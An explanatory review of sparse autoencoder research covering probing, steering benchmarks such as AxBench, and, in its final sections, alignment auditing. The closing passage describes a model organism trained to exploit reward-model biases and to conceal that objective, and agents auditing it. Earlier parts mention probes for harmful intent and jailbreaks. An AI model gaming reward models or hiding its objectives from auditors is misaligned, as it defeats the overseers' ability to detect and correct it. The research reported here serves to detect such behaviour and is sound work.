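The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. In preliminary trials, dictionary size made little difference, but probes did better with a higher L0 and when they used more latents. The team therefore used the least sparse autoencoder of each size. They acknowledge using test scores to make these choices, which if anything favoured the SAE probes. But they chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there.

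### The quiver of arrows

SAE probes could be worth having even if they usually lose, as long as they sometimes win and a user can tell when to choose them. The team tested this with what they called a "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow. A user with only the baselines picks the method with the best score on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training. The team records that method's score on separate test data. They then add SAE probes to the quiver, repeat the choice, and calculate the change:

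$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{baselines and SAE probes}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{baselines only})$$

Here is an invented example with two tasks and three methods.

| Method | Task A, validation | Task A, test | Task B, validation | Task B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

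Without the SAE probe, the user picks logistic regression both times and gets test scores of 0.89 and 0.78. With it, the user picks the SAE probe both times and gets 0.87 and 0.84. The changes are −0.02 and +0.06, so adding the SAE probe raises the test score by 0.02 on average. An SAE probe with the best test score on some task but a poor validation score would not improve the result, because the user would have had no reason to choose it.

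*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAE probes first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets because the team was comparing the best test scores. When the team had to choose by validation score instead, they could not reliably pick the better method, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the user would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test score then falls slightly. The fall comes entirely from those 14 tasks, where SAE probes did at least as well as the baselines on validation data but slightly worse on test data. This may be partly because the quiver held several SAE probes, which gave them more chances to get a high validation score by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this could count against SAE probes, but SAE probes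 also did worse when the team compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline.

### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

The team had expected SAE probes to lose under standard conditions. The harder conditions were the real test of the hypothesis.

| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No average improvement |
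| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Quiver of arrows | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average improvement |
| Shifted inputs | Altered test texts for eight tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions required a direct comparison because a user cannot choose well using validation data that have wrong labels or don't resemble the test data.

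The quiver is also a weak test when data are very scarce. With only two or three examples, the team could not hold any back for validation, so they chose methods by their training scores. Several methods usually tied with perfect scores, and the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes. At the smallest sizes, the experiment therefore measures the effect of switching to SAE probes by default. This switch should still have helped if the hypothesis were right.

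Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour would have a handful of positive examples and thousands of negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this case using spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples of spam, training on 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045. They also had a language model write extra positive examples. Linear probes gained less and less as the share of synthetic examples grew, while SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many positive examples. SAE probes may be less prone to learning the style of synthetic text, although the result comes from a single, fairly easy task.

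The clearest explanation of a failure came from tests on shifted inputs. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with French translations as the altered test set. A latent that seemed to stand for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", was accurate for English text but omitted the latent's dependence on language.

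The team also considered whether SAE probes failed because some of their latents were irrelevant to the task. They took the top eight latents for each of three tasks, had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were, and removed the lowest-ranked. This improved two of the probes, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were far smaller than the losses from the shift. The rankings were also sometimes wrong. For "living room", the model ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, yet that latent scored highest of the eight on the French text, at 0.65.

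### Pooling over tokens

These SAE probes use only the last token, which may contain little trace of a threat made halfway through an email. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Max-pooling suits latents because a latent's activity at any token may indicate that its concept is present there. A single entry of a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, so max-pooled raw activations are a weak baseline.

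Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to read:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation of token $t$. The learned vector $\mathbf{v}$ is an ordinary linear probe, and the learned vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much weight each token gets. If the threat is in the fourth sentence, the probe can give most of the weight to that sentence.

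Against baselines that read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets without max-pooling and 19.6% with it. The latter figure fell to 8.7% when the team added the new baseline. These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the comparison may have covered fewer than the 60 datasets the paper describes. Either way, the drop involves only a few datasets.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs, using a version of GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents. The tasks included detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. Max-pooled SAE probes beat probes on raw activations that read either the last token or the maximum over tokens, but Kantamneni and colleagues had found both of those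 baselines too weak. When extra computation is available, Tillman and Mossing recommended a different method, which is to prompt the model with the text and a question, such as whether the text contains violence, and then train a linear probe on the resulting activations.

The choice of baseline may not explain every disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, compares the Kantamneni results with the positive results Gallifant and colleagues obtained on Gemma models. Both teams tried pooling, so pooling alone can't explain the difference. The survey concludes that baselines clearly matter within the Kantamneni study, but that explaining the difference between the two studies would require matching their models, data and classifiers.

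### Finding faults in datasets

SAE probes might be valuable even if they classify less accurately, because people can read descriptions of the latents that a probe uses. Kantamneni and colleagues found two faulty datasets this way.

One dataset was CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent was active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it contradicted the labels were in fact ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which was labelled grammatical. The team had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the label on 25% of them.

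They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the models' majority vote. Overall, the single latent, a 128-latent probe and logistic regression were about equally accurate. On the sentences apparently mislabelled in CoLA, the single latent did best and logistic regression did worst. The single latent must therefore have done worse than the other two on the correctly labelled sentences, which means it contradicted the labels more often whether they were right or wrong.

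The other faulty dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. The best latent scored 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space, so a classifier could do fairly well on this dataset without learning anything about how people write. The latent's automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would not have revealed the problem, so the team had to look at where the latent was active.

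Logistic regression could also make both discoveries, which at first seemed to require an autoencoder. The sentences labeled grammatical that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical also exposed the errors in CoLA. For the ChatGPT texts, the team ran the logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

Autoencoders still had a practical advantage. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes the work as much easier with latents, because websites already have descriptions and examples of them. A dense probe also combines all the clues it has learned into one direction. If the full stop had been only the second or third most useful clue, the probe's strongest responses might not have revealed it, whereas a list of latents could have shown each clue separately.

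### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment

Smith and colleagues looked more closely at the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. They used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 and again found layer 20 the most reliable. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a count of its words.

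The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples, and 3,850 examples for testing generalization. The generalization examples included requests from different datasets, jailbreaks absent from training, and new kinds of innocent request. The team expected a dense probe to perform better on familiar data and thought a probe using a few latents might perform better on the new data.

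- **Dense probe.** Its AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new data.
- **One latent.** Even the best single latent was much worse and could not fit the training data.
- **Several latents.** With five or more latents, most of the gap closed, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. These probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse than the dense probe on new data.

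The original autoencoders had learned from the chat model's activations on general text, so they might have missed concepts specific to conversations. The team trained them further on real chats, which closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new autoencoders entirely on chats worked about as well.

The team also trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions to test whether it had discarded useful information. On familiar test data, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the real activations. On new data, they scored 0.048 lower with the original autoencoder and 0.039 lower after it was trained further on chats. The reconstructions therefore lacked information that made little difference on familiar requests but helped probes recognize unfamiliar ones.

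The dense probe made almost no errors, so the task could test whether SAE probes came close to it but could not show an advantage for them. The dense probe had also benefited from an autoencoder. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. A dense probe trained on the uncleaned data might have relied on those differences and generalized worse.

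Smith and colleagues suspect that the failure has a mixture of causes. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it is, the autoencoder might have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. An autoencoder also has latents for misleading clues, such as question marks, so a probe restricted to a few latents can easily pick the wrong ones.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that they were deprioritizing fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. They found the probing results disheartening but not reason enough on their own. They also cited other groups' negative results on unlearning and steering, known faults such as absorption, and successes that seemed narrow. They thought the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, though they expected the method to remain useful for exploring unexplained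 behaviour. They planned to turn to comparing models, studying model organisms of deception, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

### Whether probing tests autoencoders at all

In an exchange copied into the post's comments, Marks objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than the claim it seemed to test. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly and completely into concepts that people understand, a classifier using a few of those concepts might not generalize much better than a dense probe.

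Marks also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier doesn't count as interpretability, because nobody examines the direction it finds. If such a probe wins, people should therefore lower their estimate of how much the task needs interpretability in general. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and exclude those that shouldn't matter, as in the SHIFT method behind the SCR metric. Excluding latents this way could help when someone knows that a classifier relies on gender but has no labelled data for separating gender from profession.

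Nanda replied that this was only one of many results that changed his mind. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close without winning. The size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no concept of harmful intent or because the autoencoder is bad at finding it. He argued that if the method is to be justified by its usefulness, failure on a task people care about counts against it in either case. Smith and colleagues concede part of the objection in the post, where they say they became less sure that even an optimal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on new data.

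A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* gave more specific reasons why a perfect autoencoder could do worse than the baselines. The Kantamneni study used the same layer for every task, though the model might represent some concepts only at other layers. Other concepts might be combinations of many simple features. A dense probe can compensate for both problems by combining many weak signals, but a probe limited to 16 latents can't. Someone replied that using a single layer did favour the baselines in principle, but doubted that it made much difference.

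The "living room" latent shows why this is hard to settle on a real model, since two different explanations fit the same probing score. Gemma may represent the English phrase separately from the French one, in which case the latent is a true feature that suits the task badly. Or Gemma may have a single feature for living rooms in any language, which the autoencoder only partly captured.

On artificial data, each probe's target can be a true feature, which removes this ambiguity. Supervised probes still beat the best autoencoder on SynthSAEBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to a real limitation of current autoencoders. Marks's objection therefore can't explain the whole gap on this benchmark, although the experiment did not test generalization to new kinds of input.

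Another commenter on Smith and colleagues' post suggested testing the model's own concepts by predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of predicting labels that people have assigned. The model's concept of harm might differ from the benchmark's even if the two agree on nearly every request. A supervised probe will learn the benchmark's concept, but someone trying to understand the model needs the model's own.

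### What labels give a probe

A supervised probe is trained on labels for the concept its user cares about, and it can weight every entry of the activation to best fit those labels. An autoencoder learns its directions beforehand, without those labels, to reconstruct activations in general. An SAE probe uses the labels only to select and weight these existing directions. If no single latent matches the concept as the user defines it, the probe has to approximate it with several.

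Two studies from 2026 found the same difference in models that don't process language. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, a linear probe using all 256 entries of the activation predicted errors in estimating a neutrino's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for that task.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examined a model that predicts protein structure. At the output of the model's main component, a supervised probe detected helices with an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single autoencoder latent. For strands, another common structure, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe that used all the latents recovered about 97% of the supervised probe's F1 in that part of the model, so the autoencoder had kept most of the information but spread it over many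 latents. Unlike the supervised probe, the autoencoder could suggest concepts for which no labels existed. In related work on the same autoencoders, researchers found latents for functional patterns that were missing from a standard protein database.

When the target is known, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing SAE probes with supervised probes that have matched information. By that standard, the comparison with a single latent is informative about how people usually read autoencoders, but it is not a fair one between classifiers.

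Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that linear probes also have a weakness. The three feature directions in the earlier example were $\mathbf{v}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{v}_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $\mathbf{v}_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. A probe for the first feature, trained on examples in which each feature appears alone at strength 1, could read the first coordinate and place its threshold at 0.25, halfway between 1 and −0.5. If the first feature then appears at strength 1 together with the second at strength 2, the activation is $(0, 1.74)$, so the probe reads 0 and misses the first feature. The simple autoencoder from the same example misses it too. But the only sum of at most two directions with positive strengths that gives $(0, 1.74)$ includes $\mathbf{v}_1$, so a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation would find the first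 feature.

The paper estimates that in a realistic case, with a million concepts and 100 active at once, a search of this kind needs roughly 920 dimensions, while reading the concepts off linearly needs about 20,000. These figures leave out constant factors, but Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions lie between them.

On artificial data, searching with the true directions recovered the features almost perfectly, even in new combinations. Searching with an autoencoder's learned directions did not work as well, so the team attributes the problem more to the dictionary than to the encoder. On real activations, the team learned new dictionaries and searched with those. For Pythia-70M, this was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on the raw activations. For Gemma-2-2B, it beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets, but the paper's main claim for that model does not include beating a dense probe.

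## Steering: AxBench and the dispute over its result

Probing only reads a model's activations, while steering tests whether an autoencoder's directions affect the model's output. In January 2025, a team based mainly at Stanford University published AxBench, a comparison in which several simpler methods, including prompting, steered models better than sparse autoencoders did.

### How a latent steers a model

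One way to steer with a latent is to clamp it, which means fixing its value at some number $\alpha$ on every token. The encoder first computes the latents $\mathbf{z}$, and the researcher records what the reconstruction misses, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z})$. The researcher then replaces the value $z_f$ of the chosen latent with $\alpha$, decodes the edited latents, and adds $\mathbf{e}$ back. Without that last step, the model would run on an imperfect reconstruction, and its output could change for reasons unrelated to the latent. The unedited latents cancel out, which leaves

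$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - z_f)\,\mathbf{d}_f$$

where $\mathbf{d}_f$ is the latent's decoder direction. Suppose the "legal terminology" latent has the value 3 on one token and 0 on the next. Clamping it to 50 adds 47 times its direction to the first activation and 50 times to the second. Clamping it to 0 removes its contribution from the first and leaves the second unchanged.

The simpler method, adding a fixed multiple of $\mathbf{d}_f$, makes the same change on every token.

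### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model towards them. The team used the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with Gemma Scope autoencoders. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically generated descriptions of latents.

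Most of the methods needed examples. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary responses. The main methods were:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt that tells the model to bring in the concept even where it seems out of place. For detection, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the concept is present.
- **Finetuning.** The team trains the model further on the responses that include the concept. Full finetuning changes all the weights, LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations.
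- **Difference-in-means.** The direction is the average activation on responses with the concept minus the average on responses without it.
- **Linear probe.** The probe's weights also serve as the steering direction.
- **ReFT-r1.** This method, which the team introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.
- **Sparse autoencoder.** The team uses the latent that the description came from. In a second version, they use the latent that best separates the labelled examples.

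The detection test included difficult negative examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For steering, the model generated responses to ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. The team used five instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to score steering at that strength.

GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept ($C$), whether it was relevant to the instruction ($I$), and whether it was fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

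$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from their own runs on AxBench. With an "alcohol" latent clamped high, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response was rated 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. With a "China" latent, a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, produced a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, and a 0 on any rating makes the whole score 0.

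The table gives averages over the four layers, except that the team ran full finetuning only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, described latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
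| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The lowest score above 0 is 1, which a response gets when all three of its ratings are 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that more than 80% of the responses steered with autoencoders scored 0.

On detection, using labelled examples to choose the latent closed most of the gap between the autoencoder and the supervised methods, so much of the original deficit came from descriptions that fitted another latent better than their own. The task is also fairly easy. A classifier using only word counts from the response, without activations, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities in text written by language models.

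Better labels did not improve the steering score, which fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may still steer badly.

Difference-in-means steered better than sparse autoencoders, but its lead was 0.12 at layer 10 of the smaller model and only 0.02 at layer 31 of the larger one. Other simple methods, including the linear probe, did worse than autoencoders. So the claim in the paper's subtitle, that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, is true of only some baselines.

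Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results partly reflect the descriptions, which often refer to particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The main runs added the latent's direction. Clamping the latent instead averaged only 0.088, and this gap is unexplained, since the two methods are the same at a given strength on any token where the latent is inactive. The printed formula for clamping omits the encoder's activation function. If the code did too, an inactive latent could have a negative value instead of zero, and clamping would steer more strongly than intended.

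### Choosing latents by their effect on output

The model's output might identify the latents that steer well, even if labels on the input do not. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent two scores. They first used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to a latent's direction, to list the tokens the direction would promote. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text on which the latent is active. The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model favour those tokens.

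Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, write the output score as

$$S = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{base}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the best rank that any of the listed tokens has among the model's predictions, $p$ is the highest probability of any of them, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the list for "legal terminology" includes "tenant" and "plaintiff", and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Before amplification, the best of the listed tokens ranks 2,000th, with a probability of 0.0001, so $P$ is about 0.0001. Afterwards "tenant" ranks first with a probability of 0.3, so $P$ and the output score are both about 0.3. A latent could be active on every contract and still score zero, if amplifying it left these predictions alone.

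Arad and colleagues found that latents with high output scores steered much better, while latents with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept. After the team removed latents with low output scores, steering improved two- to threefold and, they say, matched existing supervised methods. They tested only Gemma 2 models and steered with one latent at a time.

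Wang and colleagues repeated the selection on autoencoders they had trained themselves. The steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.233 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.292 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.142 to 0.255 on Gemma-2-9B. These 70–80% gains are smaller than originally claimed but still large.

However, filtering also makes the test easier. Each concept in AxBench comes from a particular latent, so discarding the latent discards the concept too, and filtering doesn't help anyone who wants to steer towards that concept. The higher average covers only concepts with a good latent, whereas prompting was scored on all 500.

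Wang and colleagues proposed a different selection rule, based on how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This raised the three scores further, to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that number is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected latents. Comparing the scores directly gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The team also tried several subsets of latents for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, which would raise the score somewhat even if the rule were uninformative.

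Selecting only the few latents most correlated with a behaviour can also miss useful ones when a concept has split across several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose directions resemble a linear probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, including ones that a ranking by correlation would leave out.

Even a well-chosen latent may not have the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. They used three autoencoder designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found that few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction.

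Latents tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects, though these usually spanned several directions. Latents involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had widely scattered effects, as one would expect, since the right output depends on which word the model has to copy. The experiment removed latents at their natural strength, so amplifying them far beyond that strength might produce different patterns.

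### Supervised labels

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the autoencoders but replaced the automatic descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, for example with "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active. They treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post had a given tag, and scored these predictions with a version of F1 adjusted for how common the tag is. They used the best-matching pairs of latents and tags in the steering test.

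On several of the 11 sites in the new study, the autoencoders steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31). These scores are three to four times those of autoencoders on the same model in AxBench. Prompting was still clearly better. However, the new study differed from AxBench in much more than its labels.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
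| Concepts | Automatic descriptions of latents | Tags chosen by users |
| Latents tested | A sample | The 50 best matches with a tag |
| Filter on output score | No | Yes |
| Autoencoders | Less sparse | L0 of about 10 |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Intervention | Adding the direction | Clamping |
| Choice of strength | 14 values, 5 instructions | 20 values, 15 instructions at a time |

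Wu and colleagues state that they chose the steering strength separately for every concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen understood AxBench to have used one strength for all latents, so they present their separate tuning of each latent as another difference. The difference is that they used more data to choose each strength, which should make the choice more reliable.

In the new study, 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored close to AxBench's results, so the new steering procedure probably wasn't the main cause of the gain. The output-score filter helped only modestly, and sparsity made little difference. The selected latents steered better than random ones even when both had their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so part of the gain must come from choosing better latents.

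The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the researchers reused AxBench's LoRA scores without running LoRA on the new concepts. When they reran prompting, its score rose, so LoRA's might well have risen too. Prompting may have improved because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than a long, automatically generated description.

The result shows that some latents in these autoencoders steer far better than AxBench's average suggests. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the labels, or whether a user could find a good latent for an arbitrary concept. The result may not extend to other models, since the researchers could not get the method to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

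They also found that the judge made mistakes. A "Spain" latent led the model to write a code comment in Spanish, and a "cavalry" latent led it to write about a horse, but the judge gave both responses 0 for the concept. In a trial, students rated some responses higher than the judge did. The trial found no clear bias for or against any steering method, though it was too small to rule one out.

### Do more interpretable autoencoders steer better?

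Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that latents chosen mainly for matching a tag also steered towards it. Their result suggests that interpretability is correlated with steering performance. Wang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, comparing whole autoencoders instead of individual latents. They trained 90 autoencoders for three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each one's automated interpretability score and AxBench steering score.

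They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which checks, for every pair of autoencoders, whether the one with the better descriptions also steers better. If there are no ties, the correlation is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings.

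The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It was −0.22 at an L0 of 520, but each sparsity level included only 15 autoencoders, so that result is compatible with no relationship. Noise in either score would also pull the correlation towards zero.

When the team kept only the latents selected by their confidence rule, the correlation fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. They conclude that interpretability does not predict steering among the most effective latents. But the interpretability score still described the whole autoencoder, while the steering score covered only the selected latents, so the experiment did not test whether the descriptions of those latents were any good.

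A higher description score is weak evidence that an autoencoder will steer a model better. Measuring how steering with it changes the model's output is more informative.

### Whether prompting is a fair baseline

Even with better selection or better labels, autoencoders performed worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison may be unfair, since Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions. AxBench's request for a response that includes a certain concept is one such instruction. Prompting's average score also rose with model size, from 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while autoencoders stayed at about 0.165.

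Prompting is a fair baseline for the claim that autoencoders are useful for controlling a model. Users can prompt a model without collecting any examples, and it makes no difference to them that the developers spent heavily to make prompts work. Even with prompting excluded, the autoencoders would still lose in the original benchmark. Difference-in-means, which gets no obvious help from instruction training, also beat them, even when the team used the same labelled examples to choose the latents.

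A random direction of the same length would be a more useful comparison than prompting for testing the claim that a latent's direction makes the model write about a concept, but AxBench's results don't include one. Jørgensen and Hansen value steering mainly as this kind of causal test. They describe it as controlled damage to the model, so it is less suitable for products, but it can still show that a label isn't just a coincidence in one dataset. In their experiments, steering came close to prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of its remaining disadvantage came from irrelevant or less fluent responses.

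Prompting has weaknesses that AxBench does not test. Wu and colleagues mention that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks and that prompting does not explain how a model works. A model may also fail to follow an instruction. Some auditors use steering to look for behaviour that a model has learned to deny, and they can't rely on asking the model about it. A fair test of steering as a practical tool would include tasks where a sensible user has tried prompting and found it inadequate.

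### Preventing regular expressions in code

Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) worked on a problem of this kind in *Sieve*. A company wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. The tests were not supposed to use regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the answers, but had discarded both.

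The team trained new autoencoders on three layers of the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, using a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. Training took only about nine hours on an A100 GPU. They used the latents to detect regular expressions and to steer the model away from them. Setting a latent to zero suits this task because, as the clamping formula shows, it changes nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive, so in principle the rest of the code can stay as it was.

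The main baselines used directions from linear probes that the team trained on examples chosen for the purpose. Kantamneni and colleagues summarize the result as a success for removing latents when labelled data are scarce. Marks said the result, if true, would be the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a problem that researchers had encountered in practice rather than designed themselves.

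This doesn't contradict AxBench, which tests whether a method can add a concept to an answer. The experiment aimed to suppress one narrow feature of code, using autoencoders trained on code. Kantamneni and colleagues group it with a few other promising cases that each examine a single example, so it gives little indication of how often autoencoders would outperform other methods on different tasks.

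The evidence against prompting is also weaker than the evidence against probes, because it comes from the company's earlier attempts rather than a scored comparison. In the online discussion of the experiment, Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, suggested a stronger baseline, in which a program would check the output about every 100 tokens and, if it found a regular expression, go back, insert a comment telling the model not to use one, and let the model continue. Another participant urged the team to test this kind of baseline. The company had not put the autoencoder method into production because it had other priorities at the time.

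## AuditBench: finding behaviours planted in language models

Someone auditing a new model for hidden problems often doesn't know what to look for, unlike the company that wanted code without regular expressions. Interpretability tools might reveal problems that don't show in the model's answers, but with an ordinary model nobody can check afterwards whether the auditor missed anything.

Researchers can check an auditor's answer if they plant the behaviour themselves. They train a model, called a model organism, to behave in a known, unusual way, then ask an auditor to find the behaviour without saying what it is. This makes auditing a downstream task, and an auditor who can only chat with the model is a natural baseline.

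When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what the model does but not how it computes the behaviour. If they train a model to favour Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy, they can measure the bias, but they don't know whether training created one new direction in activation space or slightly changed hundreds of existing ones. An auditor might notice an active latent labelled "Eastern Europe", ask the model about the region and discover the bias, even if the label describes the latent badly. Success in an audit is therefore evidence that a tool is useful, but only indirect evidence that it has found true features.

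### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted the objective of exploiting reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters, and sometimes gives high scores to answers that people don't want. The trained model learned dozens of habits that reward models supposedly favour, and also learned to conceal why it had them.

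Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques in the exercise and says that teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents.

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so it is hard to measure how much any one tool contributed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with a language model that ran the investigation itself. This agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, but running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were both key to winning. The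 success rates may be too high, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agent. An outside auditor may not have the training data, and a single planted objective can't show which tools help in general.

### The 56 models

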